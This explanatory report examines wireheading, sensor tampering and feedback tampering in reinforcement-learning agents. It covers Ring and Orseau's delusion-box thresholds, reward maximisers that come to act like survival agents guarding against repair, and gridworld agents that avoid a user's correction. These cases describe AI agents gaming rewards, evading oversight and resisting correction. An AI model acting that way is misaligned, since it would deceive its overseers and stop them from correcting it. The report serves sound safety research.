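# Wireheading and Sensor Tampering as Failures of Goal Reference

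## What does it mean for a goal to be about a signal rather than an outcome?

Wireheading and sensor tampering both allow an artificial agent to earn a high score without doing the job its designers care about. An agent wireheads when it sets its own score by changing the stored number or the program that computes it. It tampers with its sensors when it leaves the scoring program alone but feeds it false information. Both are forms of reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. Some researchers hold that such an agent has the wrong goal, because its goal is about the score and its designers meant it to be about the thing being scored. Others hold that the agent has made no mistake, since it found the best answer to the objective its designers gave it.

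The idea goes back to an experiment on rats. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Later tests used a box where a rat could deliver the current itself, and Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Rats would work the switch and neglect food and sleep. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella for people who stimulate their own brains in this way.

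AI researchers then borrowed the word for machines that learn from a reward number. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, spells out the analogy. The rat pushes a bar and current reaches its reward centre; the machine takes an action and its observed reward goes up. (The "delusion box" of the title is an imagined device that lets an agent dictate what it observes.)

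### From the diamond to the number

In one example, a robot is in a room with a diamond, some rocks and a marked goal area. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area. A camera faces the area and sends its picture to the robot and to a scoring program. The program counts the diamonds in the picture, subtracts the number of rocks, and writes the result into a register, a small piece of the computer's memory. The robot learns from that number. A person occasionally checks the program and corrects it if it is scoring the wrong thing. The example adapts a simulated world of rocks and diamonds from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

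The outcome, or distal target, is the state of the world the designers want, which here is a diamond in the goal area. A signal, or proximal target, is anything that gives the robot or its training information about the outcome, such as the picture, the number in the register or the person's verdict. The causal chain runs from the diamond to the light on the lens, the picture, the program and then the register, with the person's corrections entering at the program. The robot could intervene at any link after the diamond to raise the number without moving a diamond.

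| Place in the chain | What the robot could do there | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Goal area | Push a diamond in | The intended task |
| Lens and picture | Cover the lens with a photograph of diamonds | Sensor tampering |
| Scoring program | Rewrite it to give every picture the top score | Wireheading |
| Register | Overwrite the number | Wireheading |
| Person | Deceive the person, or keep them away from the program | Feedback tampering |

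A definition of sensor tampering has to allow for cameras moving and light changing. Everitt and colleagues count an act as tampering with the input when it pushes the relation between the task's important features and the reading outside the range the designers intended. Turning the camera can stay within that range, but taping a photograph to the lens does not. The camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it, but the photograph breaks the relation between the picture and the diamonds.

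An agent can also get reward it should not have without tampering with any part of the chain. Suppose the program awarded a point every time a diamond entered the goal area. The robot could keep earning points by pushing one diamond in and out. This is an example of reward hacking, the general term for getting high reward in an unintended way. In this case the fault is in the designers' rule, since the camera feed is accurate and the program runs as written.

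Definitions of "wireheading" vary widely. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits the term to direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, which would cover the register and exclude the program. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) also includes corrupted observations and even corrupted beliefs. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, gives a still broader definition, under which an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal that the channel should measure. In Armstrong's example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds small pressurised domes around the world's barometers. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it also fails its designers, but Armstrong would not call that wireheading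 because the change is on the same scale as the task itself. Domes could be any size between these extremes, so there must be borderline cases. Whether anyone can draw the line without a judgement about what people want is a separate dispute.

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Everitt reported that he had stopped using the word "wireheading" because "tampering" plus the name of the thing tampered with is clearer. As a compromise, this report uses "wireheading" for altering the reward number or the program that computes it, "sensor tampering" and "feedback tampering" for those cases, and "reward tampering" for all three.

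### Reward, policy and expected total

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, sets out its parts. The agent is whatever learns and decides, in this case the robot's control software. Its policy is a mapping from the situations it perceives to the actions it takes, such as "if the diamond is to the left of the goal area, push right". The reward is a single number the agent receives at each time step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. For the robot, the scoring program is the reward function and the register holds the reward.

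The robot should not grab the largest reward available this second if that costs it more later. So the quantity to maximise is the total, which in the simplest case is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where R₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the last step. Since actions can go wrong, the agent compares policies by the average total it can expect from each. Say an episode lasts ten steps. A policy that delivers the only diamond at step 4 and leaves it there earns 1 on each of the remaining seven steps, for a total of 7. If the diamond jams against a wall one time in five, the expected total is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

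Now suppose a photograph of four diamonds is within the robot's reach. If the robot covers the lens with it by step 3 and the photograph stays in place, the program writes 4 into the register on each of eight steps, for a total of 32. Everitt and colleagues would call this the observed reward. The intended reward, the score that would reflect the designers' wishes, is zero throughout.

A utility function also assigns numbers to possibilities, either states of the world or whole courses of events, but it doesn't need to receive a number from outside. An agent built around one picks the plan with the highest expected score. A utility function for the robot could count the diamonds in the robot's own forecast of the room, in which case the contents of the register would not affect the score.

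Standard theory assumes that an agent can't tamper with its reward. In a later chapter of the textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This is a reasonable way to set up a mathematical problem, but it poorly describes a robot that could reach its own camera, program and register with its gripper.

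The textbook is also ambiguous about what the agent's goal is about. In the opening chapter, an agent must have goals that relate to the state of its environment, which suggests that its goal is about the diamonds. A few pages later, the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise the total reward it receives, which suggests that its goal is about the register. As long as nobody can tamper with the reward and the reward function is a good one, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so a reader can treat them as interchangeable without harm.

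### Warm houses and thermostats

Anna wants a warm house. Ben wants the thermostat to read 20 degrees because he has a bet on it. On an ordinary winter day they both turn up the boiler, and a neighbour watching them could not tell their goals apart. But if somebody holds a candle under the thermostat, the reading rises to 20 without the house getting warm, which satisfies Ben's goal but not Anna's.

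They differ in what would satisfy each of them. Goal reference means what a goal is about, which is the thing whose presence would satisfy it. This definition follows a familiar idea in the philosophy of desire. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends what she calls the standard view, on which a desire that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so. Whether the person feels satisfied or has good evidence is irrelevant. If the house is cold, Anna's desire is not satisfied, even if every instrument in the house reads 20.

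Behaviour alone doesn't reliably show what a goal refers to, because action also depends on belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out a widely held theory on which to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Different pairs of goal and belief can therefore produce the same act. Suppose Anna goes away for the winter and checks her thermostat on her phone. The house is freezing, but the reading has stuck at 20, so she believes the house is warm and does nothing. Ben, who only wants the reading to be 20, would also do nothing in her place. If both learned the truth, Anna would call a repairman and Ben would still leave the house cold.

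The same test works on the robot. Suppose a draught blows the photograph over the lens and the robot stops work. Its goal may be about diamonds and it believes the job is done, or its goal may be about the picture, which now satisfies it. To find out which, we can tell the robot that a photograph is covering the lens and give it a way to remove the photograph. A robot with a goal about diamonds will clear the lens and go back to work, even though the number in the register falls, while a robot with a goal about the picture will leave the photograph where it is.

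Deliberate tampering is much stronger evidence than an accident that a goal is about the signal. If a robot fetches the photograph itself, accurately predicting what the camera will then show and where the diamonds will still be, a false belief can't explain its action. In Hibbard's example of an error caused by a false belief, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, though his goal was dry hair throughout.

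Some systems are too simple for the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters is also down, towards the oxygen-free mud where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the bacteria misrepresented where the safe mud was, or that they correctly followed the local magnetic field, which was all their magnets ever tracked. Their evolutionary history fits both descriptions, because they only ever found the mud by following the field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. People clearly can think about distant things (someone who sees a chair tries to sit on the chair, not on the pattern in their retina), but it is hard to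 say what makes their thoughts about those things rather than the signals that reach them.

A robot that has only observed diamonds through one accurate camera is in much the same position as the bacteria. Its record of success fits a goal about diamonds and a goal about pictures of diamonds equally well.

### Two explanations of the covered camera

According to the reference account, tampering happens because the agent's goal is about the signal instead of the outcome. Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI a strawberry through a webcam, meaning to convey that a strawberry is among the causes of the image. The AI might learn instead that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry, and then a picture in front of the webcam would satisfy its goal. A companion piece, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016),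 adds that training may favour the wrong concept. The teacher's labels come from the end of a causal chain, so a learner that understands the chain will predict them best with a concept of whatever causes the label.

This account explains why equally capable agents can behave differently. Suppose two robots both know what covering the lens with the photograph would do. One has a goal about diamonds and leaves the lens alone, because covering it produces no diamonds. The other has a goal about the signal and covers the lens as soon as that is the easiest way to get the signal. Better knowledge of the room would not stop the second robot from tampering and, if anything, would make it better at it. The designers have to change what its goal is about. This is hard because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Ontology identification*, there is no general rule for finding "diamonds" inside an arbitrary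 program that successfully predicts a camera's output.

On the exploitation account, nothing has gone wrong inside the agent. The designers may have wanted diamonds, but they built a robot that maximises the expected total of the numbers in the register. By that measure, the photograph is worth 32 and honest work is worth 5.6. Majha and colleagues say of a reinforcement learner that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most sensible thing to do if one wishes to maximise rewards. On this view, the designers' error was to specify the wrong objective, and there was no mistake of reference, because the robot's goal refers to exactly what they specified.

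On this account, the robot will cover the camera if and only if doing so raises the expected total. If the person would notice and switch the robot off at step 4, the photograph yields two steps of reward, or 8, and a few more precautions by the designers would make honest work the better policy. Everitt and colleagues note another deterrent, which is that an agent that shares a camera with the reward function may need the view it would block.

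A covered lens alone therefore does little to distinguish the two accounts, since both predict it for a robot that pursues the number in the register. They make different predictions when the robot has a choice of exploits. Suppose it can either cover the lens with the photograph or exploit a badly written rule that rewards it for pushing one real diamond in and out of the goal area. If only the total matters, it should take whichever gives more reward. But a robot with a badly specified goal about real diamonds would push its diamond back and forth all day and never touch the camera. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes the contrast as one between "not caring about the real world" and caring about it in the wrong way. Where a robot tampers is also evidence about its goal. A robot whose goal is about the picture has a reason to cover the lens but none to overwrite the register,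 while a robot that maximises the register's number would do either, and would probably start with the register because it is less work.

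## Why would an ideal reward maximiser tamper with its own reward?

A real robot might never notice that a photograph could fool its camera, or it might misjudge how much reward the photograph would bring. Studying an agent without these limits makes it easier to see whether the motive to tamper comes from the goal itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a reward maximiser with unlimited computing power, gave it a device for rewriting everything it observes, and worked out whether it would use the device. They then did the same for three agents with goals other than reward.

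### AIXI and the delusion box

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates its environment, and it considers every program that might. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. As AIXI acts and observes, it discards every program that would have produced different observations. It then looks ahead through all possible futures, averages the total reward over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the action with the highest average. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the definition in one line. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can get more reward on average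 across all computable environments, given these weights. Nobody can build AIXI because it is uncomputable. A program could get closer and closer to AIXI's choice of action, but it could never confirm that it had reached it.

Ring and Orseau kept AIXI's way of choosing actions and generalised the rest. The starting weights can be any prior belief, written ρ, and a utility function scores the agent's history of actions and observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that their arguments therefore don't depend on AIXI's particular weights, but aren't complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call most of their results "statements" with "arguments".

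Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. At every step the agent outputs an ordinary action, such as "push right", and a program for the box. The box runs this program on the environment's observation and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. For the robot with the diamond, the box would be a programmable filter on every wire into its control software, including the one from the reward register. Nothing else in the room can read the filter's program. Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any such shortcut a real-world agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

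### When the box beats honest work

The reward maximiser receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1. It isn't certain that the box exists, and at first it doesn't even know that its actions have two parts. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, based on what it has explored so far, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

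If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not. The attempt is therefore worth at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

If it works honestly, it gets r per step in the case where the box exists. For the case where there is no box, Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work earns the maximum of 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

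The box must be the better choice once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms in P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, when r = 0.5, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when r = 0.9. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that there is a box. If honest work earns 0.5, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work is worth at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent tampers. If honest work earns 0.9, it could be worth as much as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92, so we can't yet tell from this argument whether the agent will tamper.

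A higher honest reward r raises the threshold because the agent has less to gain by tampering. A working box adds 0.5 points per step when r = 0.5, but only 0.1 when r = 0.9. The agent still risks giving up honest reward for a box that isn't there, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists before it tampers.

Designers can therefore delay tampering by rewarding honest work highly, but they can't rule it out this way. The threshold is below 1 for every r below 1, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. An agent that received the maximum reward at every step would gain nothing from the box, but few tasks allow this, since even a perfect robot receives no reward while it is carrying the diamond across the room.

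The threshold is also conservative. Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will use the box "no later than" this point, because their bound assumes that honest work yields the maximum reward if there is no box. If honest work yields r whether or not there is a box, the agent will use the box as soon as P exceeds r, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 0.67 to 0.5. If the agent can also send an honest action along with its program for the box, a failed attempt loses no reward, so the agent will try the box if there is any chance that it exists.

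The incentive to tamper also depends on how much reward tampering would bring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like these, includes a grid world with a tile that lets any agent stepping on it alter its sensors, so that every reward reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. If an agent earned 100 points a step without tampering, that would be 10⁻¹⁴ on Ring and Orseau's scale from 0 to 1, and even a tiny chance that the tile worked would justify a detour.

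### Three agents without a reward signal

To test whether the problem comes from having a reward number at all, Ring and Orseau changed the utility function and kept everything else about the agent the same.

| Agent | What earns utility | What it would have the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward number at each step | The maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | The shortest run of observations that meets the goal |
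| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Anything easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that its prior beliefs made unlikely | Nothing, for most of the time |

The goal-seeking agent is the most important of these for the question of goal reference. Its designers write a goal into its utility function, which gives 1 at the moment the agent reaches the goal and 0 at all other times. The agent can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. This agent has no register to overwrite, but it can still wirehead because Ring and Orseau define its utility function over observations alone. If the designers meant "a diamond is in the goal area", they have written something closer to "the camera shows a diamond in the goal area", and the delusion box can produce that observation at any time.

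Suppose the robot needs four steps to deliver a real diamond, so honest work is worth 1/2⁴, or 1/16. The box could show it the right picture in one step, so using the box is worth at least P × 1/2. This is more than honest work is worth if P is above 1/8. If honest work took ten steps, the threshold would be 1/512. In general, the threshold is 2^(s − n), where s is the number of steps the box needs to show a successful run and n is the number of steps honest work takes. This agent tampers to save time, so it has no reason to tamper when honest work is as quick as using the box.

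Using the delusion box is sensor tampering, since the program that judges success is intact. Hibbard accepts that an agent without a reward signal can't be an exact counterpart of the rat with the electrode, but regards the box as the natural way to extend the idea to such agents. According to the LessWrong entry *delusion box*, a reward maximiser would use the box because its utility depends purely on its inputs. The same is true of the goal-seeking agent, so removing the reward signal doesn't remove the motive to tamper.

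The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A predictor like AIXI makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors while learning an environment to which it initially gave probability ρ. If the true environment started with a probability of 2^(−100), the agent makes about 100 errors while learning it. It makes fewer errors while learning that the environment contains some kind of delusion box, because many possible environments contain one. Once the agent gives more than half its remaining probability to those environments, it programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless blank screen, and stops making mistakes.

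The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gets more utility from histories that its prior beliefs made less likely, because an unlikely history rules out many candidate environments. The box is a poor source of such histories. The agent wrote the box's program itself, so the most it can learn from the output is that it has a box. The box would also hide the environment, where the agent could learn everything else. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

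This argument has a gap if the box can produce random numbers. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the agent's preference for the real environment may depend on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. If it could, the agent could feed itself endless unpredictable static. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes how agents that seek the most unpredictable inputs are similarly distracted by noise. An agent that instead seeks information about which environment it is in would gain nothing from pure static, which looks the same in every candidate environment.

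Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems doubtful, because the agent isn't given any useful task. In the room with the diamond, it would examine whatever it understood least, and it would put a diamond in the goal area only if it expected to learn something from it. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility function is too specialised to help with the variety of agents people want to build.

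### Tampering and staying alive

An older argument suggested that AIXI would leave its reward alone. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) allows that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback, but predicts that it would probably resist because of the long-term consequences, as most people do with hard drugs. For example, an agent that neglects its battery soon stops earning reward. In 2012 Hutter still answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward, but referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper.

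In the second half of that paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. The agent can now die, meaning that something may replace its code with code that no longer pursues its utility. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They then argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent.

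While the reward maximiser's original code is running, it keeps the box's output at the maximum reward of 1. If something replaces the code, the reward drops to 0. The maximiser therefore earns 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent earns 1. The two agents give every future the same score and look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

Once the robot has fixed its reward at the maximum, the diamonds no longer matter to it. Its total reward then depends only on how long the reward stays there. A person who comes to repair the scoring program threatens that total, and so does a leak that could short-circuit the computer.

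This exact match depends on special conditions. Ring and Orseau allow only one alternative to the original code, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report zero reward. If other changes were allowed, many might leave the reward at 1, and the agent would have no reason to resist them. Ring and Orseau also assume that the box can raise the reward while letting all other information through, including the true reward, so the agent can still detect danger after tampering. Finally, they assume that the agent already knows its environment. They think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that is still learning, but they don't prove it.

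The condition about information shows when Hutter's analogy with drugs fails. Drugs damage the user's health and judgement, but a reward maximiser with this kind of box can hold its reward at 1 and still think clearly, watch for threats and recharge its battery. Hutter's argument would be stronger if the maximiser could tamper only by taping a photograph over its one camera.

The goal-seeking agent is in that weaker position because it has to replace its view of the world to fool itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue the real goal if that were safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar dilemma, since watching for danger means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it doesn't become a survival agent,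 because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything.

### Two readings of the same result

Ring and Orseau write that an agent that uses the box is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job", which fits the exploitation account. They also write that the three agents that use the box are not inherently interested in the environment, but "only in some inner value", which fits the reference account.

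On the exploitation account, the word "delusion" is misleading when applied to the reward maximiser, because this agent has no false belief about the room. It uses the box because it has correctly worked out that the box exists and how much reward it will give, and the threshold 1/(2 − r) comes from an ordinary comparison of expected rewards. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), remarks that one probably wouldn't even blame an agent for getting its reward this way, since people game systems all the time.

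But Heinisch also compares AIXI to someone trying to raise the bars on a screen by any available means, without being able to connect the bars to any pattern in the world. This comparison fits the reference account, though the goal-seeking agent supports that account better than the reward maximiser does. Its designers may have been thinking of diamonds when they wrote its goal, but a sequence of pictures satisfies it. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent already has an unlimited amount.

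The knowledge-seeking agent poses a problem for a simple version of the reference account. Its utility is also a function of its own history, and is formally no more about the outside world than the goal-seeking agent's is. The agent avoids the box because it can't easily fake what it values. So a goal defined over inputs leads to tampering only if the agent can produce the right inputs more easily or more reliably than the world does.

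The model can't show which account is right, because the same utility function is the objective the designers specified and determines what would satisfy the agent. Both sides can agree that the goal-seeking agent's goal is about its observations, but one side says the goal has the wrong referent and the other says the designers specified the wrong objective. The two accounts could be distinguished only if an agent's goal could differ from the objective its designers gave it. That can't happen here, because Ring and Orseau's agents learn about their environment but never learn what to want.

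### From ideal agents to trained ones

Unlimited computation is the model's most obviously unrealistic assumption. A limited agent might never discover a delusion box, or might discover it and use it badly. Ring and Orseau defend the idealisation because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it a useful guide to the limits of computable ones. Their result is good evidence that greater intelligence alone would not stop a reward maximiser from tampering, but it gives little indication of how capable an agent must be before it starts.

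AIXI also stands outside its environment and exchanges actions and observations with it through a fixed channel. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, concedes in the forum post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that this is unrealistic for a machine built inside our universe. Ring and Orseau relax the assumption by exposing the agent's code to the environment, but they still need the infinitely fast computer outside the environment to run that code.

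Another assumption is that the utility function scores the agent's inputs. This is true of Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents, but designers could choose differently. Wyeth calls AIXI's focus on reward "a product of its time" and not a fundamental feature. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. Hibbard proposes agents that score their own model of the world instead of their raw observations.

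The hardest assumption to carry over to trained systems is that the agent maximises expected utility. Ring and Orseau's agent pursues reward by definition, but developers of a language model don't write a utility function into it. Wyeth and Hutter note that leading AI systems are trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part. Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust the network's internal numbers, and Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't imply that the resulting network will predict its future reward and choose whatever raises it. Whether training produces such a network is an empirical question. If it does, the threshold gives a reason to expect tampering once the network is confident enough that tampering will work.

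## Does judging plans by their predicted outcomes remove the motive to tamper?

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser tampers because it compares plans by the reward it predicts it will receive. An agent could instead predict what the room will look like under each plan and run its current scoring program on that prediction.

In the earlier ten-step example, delivering the diamond at step 4 was worth 7. Suppose the robot could instead spend step 1 rewriting the program so that it outputs 100 whatever the room contains. If the robot scores plans by the register contents it predicts, the rewrite is worth 9 × 100 = 900. If it scores them by running its present program on the rooms it predicts, the rewrite is worth 0, because the goal area stays empty, and the delivery is still worth 7. In both cases the robot predicts that the register would read 100, but in the second it doesn't use that number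 to score the plan.

An agent that plans in the second way is a current-reward-function agent. For now, we assume that its program can score the room itself, not just a camera's picture of it, because covering the lens with a photograph is a separate problem.

### A change of one subscript

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to run into the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. One worry was that such a machine would give itself a bogus utility function that assigned huge rewards. Schmidhuber replied that it would first have to prove the change useful according to its current utility function. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a related design, the observation-utility maximiser, which scores possible histories with a built-in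 utility function instead of predicting a reward.

Everitt and colleagues put the change into a formula. Let k be the present step and m the last one. S_t is the state of the room at step t, Θ_t is the reward function in force at step t, and R(S_t; Θ_t) is the reward which that function gives to that state. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

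A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The two sums differ only in the subscript on Θ. In the first, the agent can raise the total by changing a later reward function. In the second, Θ_k scores every future state and is already in place when the agent chooses its action, so the agent can't influence the scoring.

A machine that keeps its present utility function can still have a motive to tamper if that function scores the wrong thing. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function adds up "reward inputs", which are numbers that arrive from the environment. A machine could protect this function perfectly and still take control of whatever sends the numbers. Schmidhuber describes a case where the machine maximises reward by repeating one pleasure-centre-activating action forever, and may then delete most of its own software.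 The function in Everitt and colleagues' second sum scores states of the room, so a bigger number from outside doesn't raise the score.

### Which paths lead to reward

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a motive to tamper. These have nodes for the agent's actions, for things in the world and for the rewards the agent maximises. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can affect the second. The agent can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. The diagrams can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

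For the standard agent, the first action A₁ can reach the reward R₂ by two paths:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where the agent changes the room
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where the agent changes the reward function

The designers want the agent to use the first path, and using the second is tampering. For a current-reward-function agent, R₂ depends on S₂ and Θ₁. Θ₁ existed before the agent acted, so no arrow runs from A₁ to Θ₁ and the second path is gone.

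However, a longer path may remain. If the agent's reward function changes, its later actions will change too, and they will affect the room:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent still scores R₃ with Θ₁, but it now has a reason to care about Θ₂, because Θ₂ will control what it does next. Whether this path exists depends on how the agent plans. An *anticipating* agent takes into account that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. An *indifferent* agent plans as if all its later actions will serve the function it has now, which removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. (Everitt and colleagues call them "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it undoes its own earlier work when its objective changes, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and later carrying them out again.)

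### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a gridworld, a simulated room divided into tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile. The agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. A user stands on another tile, and when the agent visits the user, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter −1, as the user wants. But the parameters start out reversed, so at first the agent gets +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The designers intend the agent to visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles.

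Say the room contains one diamond and two rocks, and compare what each agent earns per step once it has finished moving things.

The standard agent can get 2 per step by leaving the parameters alone and gathering both rocks. If it accepts the user's correction and gathers the diamond, it gets 1. Its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and gather the diamond and both rocks, which gets it 1 + 2 = 3.

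The anticipating agent scores every plan with its initial function. Gathering only the rocks is worth 2 per step. If the agent flipped the diamond parameter, it would later gather the diamond as well as the rocks, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If it visited the user, it would later gather the diamond and leave the rocks, which is worth −1. So it avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.

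The indifferent agent also first plans to gather rocks, but it assumes it will keep doing so whatever happens to the parameters. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, who stands between it and the rocks. After it passes the user, its current function rewards diamonds, so it makes a new plan and gathers the diamond.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Score by the user's wishes |
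|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Anticipating | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Indifferent | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, the anticipating agent satisfies the user's wishes less well than the agent that wireheads, even though it never changes a parameter. Avoiding the user is also a form of tampering, because it stops the user from correcting the reward function. Scoring plans with the present function removes this agent's motive for wireheading but gives it a motive for feedback tampering.

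The indifferent agent does well here partly because of where the user is standing. It has no motive to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks until the end. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest path to the rocks, it would step on the tile and flip the parameter without taking the consequences into account.

### Protecting a goal or leaving it open to correction

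An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), tested the same idea on agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface that, because of a bug, also accepts a command that changes the agent's utility function so that it always returns 1. The agent will send the command if it scores the future with its future utility function. It will not if it uses its present function and anticipates how the change would affect its play, because afterward it would be equally satisfied with any move and so would win fewer games.

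Hibbard had already proved a version of this result, but his agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement, which leaves open what happens in a tie. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the anticipating agent is safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily, because any change it makes will leave its actions optimal by its original utility function. The proof doesn't cover agents that overlook the effects of modifying themselves. These agents are indifferent to whether they modify themselves, so they could damage their own circuitry by accident.

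The anticipating agent has its own problems. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist when they try to correct it. If they meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, because further learning could change its present goal. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually reduces utility in the short run.

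Designers therefore must decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They could make this choice unknowingly when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action according to what the agent will actually do next, may be naturally anticipating. They suggest that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available action will follow, may be naturally indifferent.

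### How the motive can come back

The gridworld results depend on three assumptions about the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues accept that these may not fully hold in many settings.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can read the function. Suppose a second robot guards a store of diamonds and opens the door only to robots whose scoring program rewards sharing. Our robot might then rewrite its program to get the door open. Its present function would give that plan a high score, because more diamonds would reach the goal area. Everitt and colleagues mention the general case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Both the indifferent agent and the anticipating one could have this motive to tamper.

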